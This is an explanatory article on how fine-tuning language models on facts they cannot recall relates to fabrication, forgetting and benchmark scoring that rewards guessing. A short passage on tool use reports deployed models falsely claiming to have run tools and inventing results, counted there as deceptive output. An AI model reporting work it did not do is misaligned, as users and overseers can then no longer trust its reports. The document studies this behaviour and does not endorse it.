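# What language models learn about behaving from fine-tuning content they cannot verify

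## When does training content go beyond what a model knows?

Large language models produce text by predicting one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers usually build them in stages. During pre-training, they train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but has not been trained to follow instructions. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts, pair each one with an answer they consider good, and train the model to reproduce those answers. People write some of the answers, and other language models write the rest.

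Pre-training leaves a lot of factual information in the weights, so a base model can usually complete "The capital of France is" from memory. Stored knowledge is what a model can recall without documents or tools (the research literature mostly calls this "parametric knowledge"). Whoever writes the SFT answers knows different things and may have a search engine, so the answers can easily contain facts the model lacks.

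Suppose a training prompt asks where the band Oasis played its first gig, and the answer is the Boardwalk club. If a model can already recall this, the example is harmless and shows it how to answer a short question briefly. A smaller model may have no usable memory of the fact. The same text, though true and well written, then trains it to give an answer it cannot recall.

Whether a claim goes beyond what a model knows depends on the model. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Stick to What You Know* using OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations often used for SFT. They split its answers into single claims and tested two base models on the 39,853 claims that call for factual or procedural knowledge. Qwen3-4B could consistently recall 79.4% of them and OLMo-3-7B 80.7%. Each model failed to consistently recall about a fifth of the claims, though not necessarily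 the same ones.

Whether a model knows a claim is also independent of whether the claim is true. Under Becker and colleagues' definitions, good evidence can support a claim that the base model has never absorbed, and a base model can hold false beliefs. An editor who removes every factual error from a dataset may therefore still leave in claims that the model doesn't know.

### Unknown, contradicted and uncheckable

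Training content can outrun a model in three ways, and experiments on one of them do not automatically carry over to the others.

The simplest case is unknown content, meaning a claim, true or false, that the model cannot produce and has no firm belief against. When asked where a place called Benedict is located, one Google model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas on different attempts. The reference answer is Hubbard County. Such scattered answers suggest the model has no belief about where Benedict is.

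Contradicted content conflicts with something the model already represents as true. To study the effect of new facts without this conflict, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used real facts and tested which ones the model lacked. Inventing facts would have been easier, but an invented fact that places Barack Obama's birth in London contradicts something the model probably knows, so the experiment would measure the effect of revising knowledge instead of adding to it. Inventing the person as well avoids the conflict but represents few real cases, because new facts given to a model are usually about subjects that appeared in its earlier training data.

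There is some evidence that the distinction can be detected inside the model. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) sorted statements into familiar, novel and dissonant. "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" is a familiar statement, an ordinary fact from the paper's source data. A novel statement gives the invented Sylvan Myrthil the invented mother tongue Sylvan, and a dissonant one would give Darrieux a language other than French. Standard classifiers could tell the three classes apart with high accuracy using simple statistics of GPT-2's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing a text) and gradients (the direction in which training on the text would push the weights). GPT-2 is small and old, so this result shows that the separation is feasible but is only weak evidence of how cleanly it works in current models.

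True statements can also be contradicted content. If a country changes its prime minister after a model's training data ends, an example naming the new one conflicts with what the model has stored. Nothing in the weights indicates that the fact has changed, so the model can't distinguish the update from a falsehood, as *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) points out.

The remaining case covers claims that nobody in the model's position could check. It includes later events that don't conflict with anything the model has learned, such as the result of a match that had not yet been played. Unlike with unknown content, a larger model or more training text from the same period would not help. A larger model trained on the same text might well know where Benedict is, but it could not know the score of a future match.

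Personal experience is another common source of uncheckable claims, because people who write example conversations write as people. *Robots-Dont-Cry (2022)* asked raters which utterances in dialogue datasets a machine could truthfully make. About 30% of the utterances in one collection of crowdworkers' chit-chat failed this test, as did about 14% in a collection where the writers had to base the conversation on Wikipedia articles. These are rough estimates from around 100 utterances per dataset, but a model that learns to imitate such a dataset still learns to claim, fairly often, experiences it has not had.

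Fine-tuning examples can also go beyond what a model knows when they describe actions. An example answer might state that the assistant ran a program and all the tests passed. If the example includes the log of that run, the log supports the claim, and the model's stored knowledge hardly matters. If the log is missing, the example shows the assistant reporting work that it did not do. Deployed models do produce such reports. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists false claims of tool use, complete with invented results, among the recognised forms of deceptive output. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) counted these claims across 13 models, only in runs that ended in a wrong answer, and found rates from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B.

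The software used to run the models accounts for a good part of that behaviour. Among the proprietary models, 469 of the wrong runs contained no tool call, and in 462 of these the model had written the tool request and the final answer in one go. The software accepted the final answer and stopped before the tool could run. Another model, Qwen2.5-14B, called its tools in 61% of runs under this software and in 93.5% under its native interface. These counts don't show how much of the remaining behaviour comes from fine-tuning.

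### Two things called hallucination

Most of the research on this subject describes its results in terms of hallucination, and researchers use the word for two different failures.

One meaning of "hallucination" is fabrication, in which a model states a specific claim for which it has no stored basis, such as that Benedict is in Louisiana. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) uses the word mainly in this sense. It examines what a model outputs when a question lies outside its knowledge, and whether the model could learn to say "I don't know" in those cases.

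The other is factual forgetting, where the model answered a question correctly before fine-tuning and answers it wrongly afterwards. Gekhman and colleagues define the hallucinations they study this way. So do Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, which explicitly distinguishes these errors from those that come from gaps in pre-training. "Forgetting" here describes the outcome, since we can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the fact is gone from the weights or is still there while the fine-tuned model produces something else.

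Fabrication and forgetting can occur separately. A model may confidently invent birthplaces for obscure people yet answer every old question as well as before. Another may lose half its geography but answer "I don't know" when asked about the missing facts.

The choice of test determines which failures an experiment can detect. Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy on test questions that shared no people or places with the training examples. Fine-tuning therefore could not teach the model answers it didn't already know, so all versions scored about zero on questions the base model could not answer. Differences between versions had to come from questions it could answer. This test is a sound way to measure forgetting, but it can hardly detect fabrication, because an accuracy score counts "Texas" and "I don't know" as equally wrong when the answer is Hubbard County.

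### Measuring what a model knows

All of this depends on identifying which facts a given model knows, and no one can read that directly off the weights. The most widely reused procedure is SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which Gekhman and colleagues introduced in the same study. It counts an answer as known if the model gives that answer when asked. They applied it to PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, using EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions generated from the Wikidata database.

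1. Build ten prompts. Each begins with four solved questions of the same type, picked at random, and ends with the question under test. The solved questions are necessary because a base model has no habit of answering questions and needs to see the format.
2. For each prompt, take the greedy answer, which results from choosing the most probable token at every step (a "temperature" of 0). This gives ten answers.
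3. For each prompt, draw another 16 answers at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that sometimes lets less probable tokens through. This gives 160 more.
4. Compare all 170 answers with the reference answer, counting only exact matches, and sort the question by the rules below.

| Category | Correct greedy answers, out of 10 | Correct sampled answers, out of 160 | Share of EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
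| HighlyKnown | all 10 | any number | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | 1 to 9 | any number | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none | at least 1 | 17% |
| Unknown | none | none | 36% |

One of the real questions is what kind of work Scott McGrew does, and the reference answer is "journalist". None of the ten greedy answers, which include "film director" and "actor", is correct, so the question can't be in the top two categories. The sampled answers include "musician" but also "journalist", and one correct sample is enough to make the question WeaklyKnown. If all 160 samples had been wrong, it would be Unknown.

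Journalism is a common occupation, so a model that knows nothing about McGrew could still guess it in 160 tries. The line between WeaklyKnown and Unknown therefore depends partly on luck, and a lucky guess is more likely for some questions than for others. PaLM 2-S got every try wrong on under 5% of the training questions about which country a place is in, compared with about 52% of those about which record label represents a musician.

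To check their labels, Gekhman and colleagues inspected 100 answers that had failed the exact match. They found that 90 were wrong and the other ten were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail. Stronger evidence is that fine-tuned models answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so few known facts can have been mislabelled as Unknown. They also tried a method that takes less compute, which shows the model the reference answer and asks whether it is true. It labelled as Unknown far more questions that the model could answer. Using fewer than ten prompts had a similar effect. Their main method took more than 15 million model runs to label the full dataset.

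SliCK classifies a question as Unknown if the model never gives the right answer, whether its wrong answers vary or are all the same. But a model that gives the same wrong city 170 times seems to have learned that answer, so the reference answer is contradicted content for that model. Experiments that train on SliCK's Unknown facts may therefore include some contradicted ones.

Kang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the unfamiliarity score. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, they show the base model (Llama 2 7B) a few solved examples, sample 12 answers to each question and count the wrong ones. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct letter. The score is about 0.1 if that probability is 90%, and about 1.4 if the model gives all four letters equal probability. They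 classify fine-tuning examples that score above a chosen threshold as unfamiliar.

The score uses 12 answers instead of 170, so it takes much less compute but is noisier, and it does not separate what the model says by default from what it says occasionally. However, it forms a scale, so Kang and colleagues can plot how behaviour changes as questions become less familiar. The MMLU version also measures more than missing facts. If a model fails a mathematics question because it reasons badly, the score still counts the question as unfamiliar.

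Both methods need short questions with a single answer, and real SFT examples rarely take that form. For longer text, Becker and colleagues test recall of each claim separately.

### Encoded, but out of reach

Any division of content into known and unknown is a simplification. SliCK's two middle categories together hold 40% of EntityQuestions. Kaplan and colleagues, who reused the method on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, dropped both and kept only the extremes. Becker and colleagues sort claims into two bins and list this as a limitation of their study, since a model may know something partially or only under certain phrasings.

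*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that rewording a question made no significant difference, but reversing it did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts present in its weights when the question followed the order of the source text (where did Oasis play first?) and 74% when it ran the other way (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder. The rewording result is consistent with SliCK's need for ten prompts, because those prompts vary the solved examples and keep the question's wording the same.

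These results depend on a distinction between a fact being encoded, meaning present somewhere in the weights, and being recallable. Calderon and colleagues test for encoding by giving the model the original Wikipedia passage up to where the answer appears. The fact counts as encoded if most of the model's continuations are right, or if most of its answers are right when a direct question follows the same passage. The fact counts as known only if the model correctly answers four separate questions, two in each direction, without the passage.

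Small models often have not encoded a fact at all, while frontier models usually have but cannot always recall it. Gemma3 1B had not encoded 85% of the Wikipedia facts tested, and the 27B version had not encoded 23%. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98%, but they could not directly recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% from the least visited, but its recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. Developers very likely train on Wikipedia, so a 95% encoding rate is unlikely for a company's internal procedures.

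Questioning a model can also miss knowledge that its internal states reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a question as the fraction of pairs, each made of one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

K = (number of pairs with score(correct) > score(incorrect)) / (number of pairs)

The score can be external, based on the probabilities the model gives to its own output, or internal, based on a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, measured knowledge was 40% higher on average with the internal score than with the best external one. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so its size depends on the model.

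They took their questions from EntityQuestions, as SliCK does, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 9% of the questions, the correct answer never appeared in the samples, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer when the researchers added it by hand. SliCK samples only 170 answers per question, so it would almost certainly label such a fact Unknown.

A small hint can be enough for a model to recall a fact. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies only the first token of the right answer and lets the model finish, with equally plausible wrong first tokens as a control. Reasoning before answering also helps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave simple factual questions with nothing to work out to models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on and off. Within 100 attempts, the models reached correct answers with reasoning on that they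 practically never reached with it off. Part of the gain did not depend on the content of the reasoning. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think" repeated over and over, its accuracy on EntityQuestions rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Most of the gain came from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning, but when those facts were wrong, the final answer was more often wrong too.

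The same fact can therefore be within a model's reach in one SFT example and beyond it in another. Other facts about Oasis can help the model recall the Boardwalk, but only if the answer states them first. When an answer opens with the club's name, a recall test with reasoning switched on would overstate what the model can supply.

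## Why might copying a better-informed writer teach a model to guess?

SFT trains a model to reproduce an answer whether or not the model could have recalled it. The worry that this teaches guessing predates the experiments on it. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, made the argument in 2021. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought it to a wider audience in a talk in April 2023, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg published a longer written version the same month.

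The argument starts from the premise that SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, in which a developer records an expert's actions and trains a model to make those actions as probable as possible. The expert acts on what they know, but the record usually contains only the actions.

### The argument

Gao considered what a perfect imitator would do. Let x be the writer's answer to some question, and let h be whatever the writer knew and the model does not. The probability of each answer is then

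P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

The sum runs over everything the writer might have known. P(h) is the model's own estimate of how likely each possibility is, since it has no other information. Drawing an answer from P(x) gives the same results as picking an h at random according to P(h), then answering as the writer would have after seeing that h. A writer who has looked up a fact states it plainly, so the model picks a possibility and states it just as plainly.

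Suppose a writer has looked up where a little-known band played its first gig. The model assigns 50% to Manchester, 30% to Liverpool and 20% to Leeds. The writer would give only the city's name, whichever city it was, so if the model imitates the writer perfectly, it names each city at those rates. If its estimates are sound, it is right with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. It never answers "I don't know", because the writer wouldn't have written that, whatever they had found. Always choosing the most probable city would raise its accuracy to 50%, but its answers would sound just as certain.

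The training objective penalizes hedging here. The loss on an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the writer's answer. With the probabilities above, the expected loss is 1.03, the lowest a model with these estimates can reach. If the model moved half of its probability to "I don't know", the expected loss would rise to 1.72.

Suppose that one writer in ten failed to find the answer to a question and wrote "I don't know". A model that imitates these writers will abstain on that question 10% of the time, even if it could answer with certainty. Its abstention rate depends on the writers' knowledge instead of its own, which is why Gao called behaviour cloning miscalibrated. The mismatch should be a little smaller in real data, because facts that are obscure to a model are often obscure to people too.

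In principle, a developer could fix this by putting everything the writer knew into the prompt. Gao thought this impractical because so much of what people know in a conversation stays implicit. Also, when the developer leaves something out, the model fills the gap with a guess that looks like a normal answer, so the developer gets no warning.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman made the same point by describing a language model as holding a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph and outputs text. If a training example asks for the genre of Star Wars and the answer is "Sci-Fi", the model learns to output a fact it already has. But if an example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and "Solo" is missing from the graph, the same kind of training step teaches the model to output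 a name that its knowledge doesn't support.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, limited the argument to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. This excludes creative writing and tasks such as summarising, where the prompt supplies the facts. He saw two possible results of training a model on an answer it does not know. The model may memorise that one answer, which achieves little because SFT is meant to affect answers to new questions. Or it may generalise from the example and learn to make things up.

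Goldberg wrote that this argument "provably holds", which is too strong. Gao's formula is a theorem about a perfect imitator, but only experiments can show how a real network generalises from thousands of examples. The network might learn something narrower, such as that the answer to a "where" question is a place name, or that answers in this dataset are short. Goldberg also considered memorisation harmless, but Kaplan and colleagues have evidence that newly learned facts interfere with stored ones.

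He also described SFT as teaching the model "to lie", and a reader asked below the post how training on true answers could do that. The predicted habit is fabrication rather than lying, because every answer in the dataset may be true and the model need not disbelieve any of them.

### Do the premises hold?

The argument holds only if the SFT data contains claims the model can't recall. Becker and colleagues' results for OASST1 show that real datasets can contain many such claims.

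It also matters whether a model has some internal signal that it knows an answer. If it does, it could learn to answer when the signal is strong, and training on the Solo example would weaken that tendency. Without the signal, the network could not distinguish the Solo example from the Star Wars example, and even a dataset of well-known facts would teach it to answer everything.

Schulman believed that models have this signal, at least for simple questions. The classifier experiments in *Inside-Out* support this, as does the calibration of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, where the probability the pre-trained model gave to an answer closely matched how often that answer was right. Choosing among four labelled options is an easy case, though, and a model could be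 well calibrated on it but still have a poor signal when it has to write a name with no options to choose from.

If the signal exists, removing unknown content from a dataset solves only part of the problem, because the remaining examples don't show the model what to do when the signal is weak. Schulman wanted SFT data to include answers that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit an error. He expected these answers to teach the model how to hedge, but not when to do it.

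To teach a model when to say "I don't know", Gao, Schulman and Goldberg all looked to reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards or penalises them. Made-up answers are usually wrong, so they should score badly over time. But GPT-4 was less well calibrated after RL than before it. A likely reason RL as then practised might disappoint, Schulman said, was that OpenAI's scoring system learned from people's rankings of answers, so it captured which of two answers people preferred but not how much better or more correct it was. He added that people tend to approve of "what sounds right". Goldberg pointed out that RL cannot reward "I don't know" if the model never produces it, so he suggested doing some SFT on such answers first, while warning that the model might then abstain too often.

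### Two early objections

Readers of Goldberg's post soon raised a result from the InstructGPT paper that seemed to contradict the argument. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, first with SFT on about 13,000 prompts and then with RL from human feedback (RLHF). A chart in the paper shows the SFT models hallucinating less than both the base models and the RLHF models. Another reader replied that the chart pools models of different sizes, and that SFT beat RLHF on this measure only at the largest size.

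A better reply is that the chart covers only closed-domain tasks, such as summarising, where the answer should contain nothing that is absent from the input. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Goldberg explicitly excluded such tasks from the argument, so this result neither refutes nor supports the claim about recalled facts. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on the TruthfulQA test, but that comparison is between the base model and the finished model, so it cannot isolate the effect of SFT.

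The other objection was that ordinary fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network. Training on the Solo example makes the model more likely to say "Solo" the next time someone asks, so it learns the fact as well as the habit of answering. One reader compared this to pre-training, which supposedly doesn't teach models to make things up.

That comparison fails, because pre-training on entirely true text also leads to false output. Kalai and colleagues prove this by relating the production of statements to the judging of them. Take a collection in which half of the statements are valid and half are random errors. Use the model as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. When the model is calibrated and possible errors far outnumber valid answers, then roughly

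rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

Birthdays follow no pattern, so the judge can do little better than guess at random on a birthday that never appeared in training. It will be wrong about half the time, which puts the lower bound on false output close to 100%. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive an estimate for other facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

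Pretraining has the same problem as Gao's perfect imitator on a larger scale, since people who write web pages also know things that the model does not. The base model therefore already guesses when SFT begins. That leaves a more modest criticism of SFT, which is that it turns guessed continuations of a document into direct answers to a user's question and misses a chance to teach abstention.

The objection is partly right, since fine-tuning can store new facts. But learning one film's title doesn't help the model with other films it has never encountered, while a habit of answering applies to every question.

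### Copying a stronger model

In early 2023 many developers began fine-tuning small open models on the outputs of OpenAI's much larger ones. Stanford researchers built Alpaca, a well-known example, from Meta's LLaMA model. Schulman predicted that a small model trained this way would learn to follow instructions but would also hallucinate more, because the larger model's answers would contain facts that the small model had not learned. Goldberg added that the small model might also learn to abstain on questions that it could answer and the larger model could not.

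In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on public ChatGPT conversations. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of their best model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4 judged 57% of the LLaMA base model's outputs to have an authoritative tone, compared with 99% after training on 20 million tokens of conversation, the smallest amount in that comparison. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, an imitation model copied the layout of ChatGPT's answer, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but the content was completely wrong.

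Accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, fell from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter one. ChatGPT scored 31%. These results fit Schulman's prediction but are weak evidence for the mechanism behind it. Gudibande and colleagues did not sort the training claims by whether LLaMA had already learned them, so the tone could have come from examples with familiar content. The researchers attribute the lower scores to a mismatch between conversational training data and the format of the test.

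They also trained the same models on about 6,000 short question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions, and accuracy rose to 22% and 27%. So data from a stronger model does not always lower accuracy, though accuracy alone can't show whether the models also fabricated more.

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, counted abstentions separately. They had the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA answer questions from TriviaQA. Where a model was right, they kept the correct answer as training data, and where it was wrong, they replaced its answer with "I don't know". This gave them one dataset that matched the knowledge of the smaller model and another that matched the larger. They fine-tuned the smaller model on each, for one to five passes through the data, and tested it on 17,524 new questions. Averaged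 over the five runs, the results were:

| Source of the training answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| The 13B model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

Training on the larger model's answers made the smaller model attempt about 1,574 more questions, and it got half of them wrong. The share of wrong answers among all the questions it attempted rose from 9% to 16%.

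This pattern is what we would expect if the argument is right, but it may have a simpler explanation. The larger model got more questions right, so its dataset contained fewer "I don't know" answers, and that alone might make a model trained on it abstain less. To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to keep the number of abstentions the same and change only which questions receive them. Wee and Baghdadi also tested only one pair of models, and the number of wrong answers varied a lot from run to run (from 426 to 1,072 with the model's own data). They used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters, so their experiment barely tests the objection that full fine-tuning also updates knowledge.

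### Tests that reward guessing

The scoring rule determines which of the two models in the table is better. The model trained on the larger model's answers is more accurate, at 45% compared with 40% for the model trained on its own answers. If each wrong answer subtracts one point, the two models tie at about 6,339 points. If each wrong answer subtracts three points, the model trained on its own answers scores much higher.

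Kalai and colleagues base a separate explanation of guessing on this dependence. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p expects p points from answering and none from abstaining, so it should always answer, however small p is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a fabrication.

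They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and charging t/(1 − t) points for an error. The expected score from answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points. The model that is 50% sure of Manchester would expect 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point from answering, so it should abstain. Goldberg had suggested much the same for RL, with a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strong penalty for errors.

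The scoring argument doesn't depend on unknown content in the SFT data. It predicts that a model will guess even after SFT on perfectly matched answers, if developers then reward it for accuracy or choose between versions by accuracy. The behaviour-cloning argument predicts guessing even if nobody runs a benchmark, so we can't tell which cause is at work just by seeing a finished model guess. The scoring argument also implies that RL won't necessarily stop the guessing, since an all-or-nothing reward for correctness would encourage it.

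*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on four frontier models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. For GPT-5, the reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. Accuracy also fell for the other three models. A developer who compares versions by accuracy would therefore reject a change that removes most of GPT-5's errors. This demonstrates an incentive to guess, but it doesn't show that any of these models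 guesses because of the scores its developer used.

Instructions reduced some of the guessing. On a scale where an error costs one point, GPT-5's score without the remedy rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated that abstaining would earn half a point. But under the equivalent of a three-point or nine-point penalty, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better by never answering.

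## Does training on unknown facts damage what the model already knew?

The behaviour-cloning argument predicts fabrication, but Gekhman and colleagues measured factual forgetting in an experiment that much of the later work builds on. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, varied the share of answers the model did not know, and checked how many other questions it could still answer.

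Each training set had 6,142 questions of 12 types, such as where a place is or who someone married. The researchers held the size and the mix of types constant and changed only the share of questions that SliCK had labelled Unknown. They trained all the model's weights for 50 passes through the data, by which point the model reproduced every training answer.

Models trained on more Unknown examples did worse on the test. Their training sets also had fewer Known examples, which may have caused the lower scores. To separate the two effects, Gekhman and colleagues also trained on each set with the Unknown examples removed. When they stopped training at peak accuracy on a separate set of development questions, after 5 to 10 passes, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, it made a large difference, which grew with the share of Unknown examples in the original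 set. Models trained only on the Known examples lost very little accuracy between the peak and the end, so long training alone does not explain the harm.

The harm comes late because the model learns unknown facts slowly. At the peak it had fitted most of the Known examples, meaning that it gave the training answer when asked, but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. It fitted the rest in later passes, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it did so. Gekhman and colleagues summarised this with a straight line, fitted to the results after every pass of every run:

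accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the number of Known examples the model has fitted, divided by the size of the whole training set, and U is the same fraction for Unknown examples. The line accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

If a training set is half Known and half Unknown, a model that has fitted 90% of the Known half and 10% of the Unknown half early in training has K = 0.45 and U = 0.05. The line then predicts an accuracy of 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4 = 39.8%. Once the model has fitted everything, K and U are both 0.5 and the predicted accuracy is 36.4%. Gekhman and colleagues measured 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% at the end for this mixture, so the predictions are two to three points too low, but the size of the drop is about right.

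By the same line, learning the 3,071 Unknown facts in that set lowers test accuracy by 4.15 points, or about 435 of the 10,481 test questions. The model loses roughly one old answer for every seven new facts it learns, counting only the old answers that the test covered.

Early stopping therefore looks like an easy way to avoid the damage, but Gekhman and colleagues caution that it may work less well when a dataset mixes many tasks, since performance on each task can peak at a different time.

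Accuracy also fell on seven types of question that were not in the training set, such as who founded an organisation. It dropped by up to 6 points on these, compared with up to 14 on the types in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned the behaviour of producing answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Later experiments give reasons to doubt that interpretation.

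### Which facts the model loses

Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one SliCK category at a time, again with 6,142 examples, and on a set with the natural mix of categories in EntityQuestions. Each cell below gives accuracy in percent, first at early stopping and then after 50 passes.

| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
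| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

Training only on Unknown facts cut accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from 95.6% to 55.8%, so the model lost many of the facts it had seemed to have learned best. But this is an extreme case. Training on the natural mix, more than a third of which was Unknown, lowered accuracy on the same questions by only 2.5 points.

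Training on MaybeKnown examples, which cover facts the model recalls unreliably, gave the highest overall accuracy. Compared with training on HighlyKnown examples, the facts the model knows best, it raised accuracy on MaybeKnown questions by about ten points, with almost no loss of accuracy on other questions. This may be because MaybeKnown examples give the model practice at recalling facts, which it hardly needs for facts it already knows well.

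In a related result, Kaplan and colleagues found that training a small model only on well-known facts cut its accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from about 15% to 5%, while training it on a mixture that included Unknown facts left accuracy near 14%.

### Other models and more ordinary data

Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model, but the effect has since appeared in other models. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy reached 93% within the first two passes, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. Without those facts in training, it stayed near 96%. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, ended 11 to 12 points below the versions trained only on known facts. They lost more on MaybeKnown questions, about 18 to 19 points.

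Training fewer weights does not prevent the damage. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The model could learn 500 new facts perfectly, but its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, fell as the number of new facts grew.

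Fine-tuning on bare facts damages existing knowledge more than ordinary instruction training does. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset, accuracy on facts the model knew well rose from 82% to 87%, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth pass. On the 229-question test, that is about six fewer correct answers than at the start and 17 fewer than at the peak. Accuracy ended lower, as in the controlled experiments, but a net loss of six answers is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

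### Habit, capacity or interference?

Kaplan and colleagues describe three possible causes of the forgetting. If SFT teaches a habit of answering without grounds, a given number of unknown facts should do similar damage whatever the facts are about. If the network is running out of capacity, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and spread widely across the old ones. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, the damage should depend on how closely the new subjects resemble the old ones.

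To separate these predictions, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts that all answered "Which country is X located in?" with a real country. Only the place name X, which they call the key, differed between conditions. They made name-like keys by cutting real place names into tokens and recombining the pieces, so Bergamo and Pasadena produced "Bergadena". The other keys were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

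The model learned all the new facts with both name-like keys and identifiers, in sets of a thousand to a million facts. Training on a million facts with name-like keys lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points. With identifiers, that accuracy fell by 0 to 4 points at every set size.

Limited capacity is unlikely to explain this result, since the same network learned a million identifier facts and kept nearly all of its old answers. The choice of answers also made little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels, the model still lost 38 to 41 points after training on a million name-like keys and about 4 after training on a million identifiers. But they kept the countries roughly equally frequent. Pletenev and colleagues found that when a few answers dominate the training data, the model tends to fall back on them,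 so an unbalanced dataset may do damage that this control could not detect.

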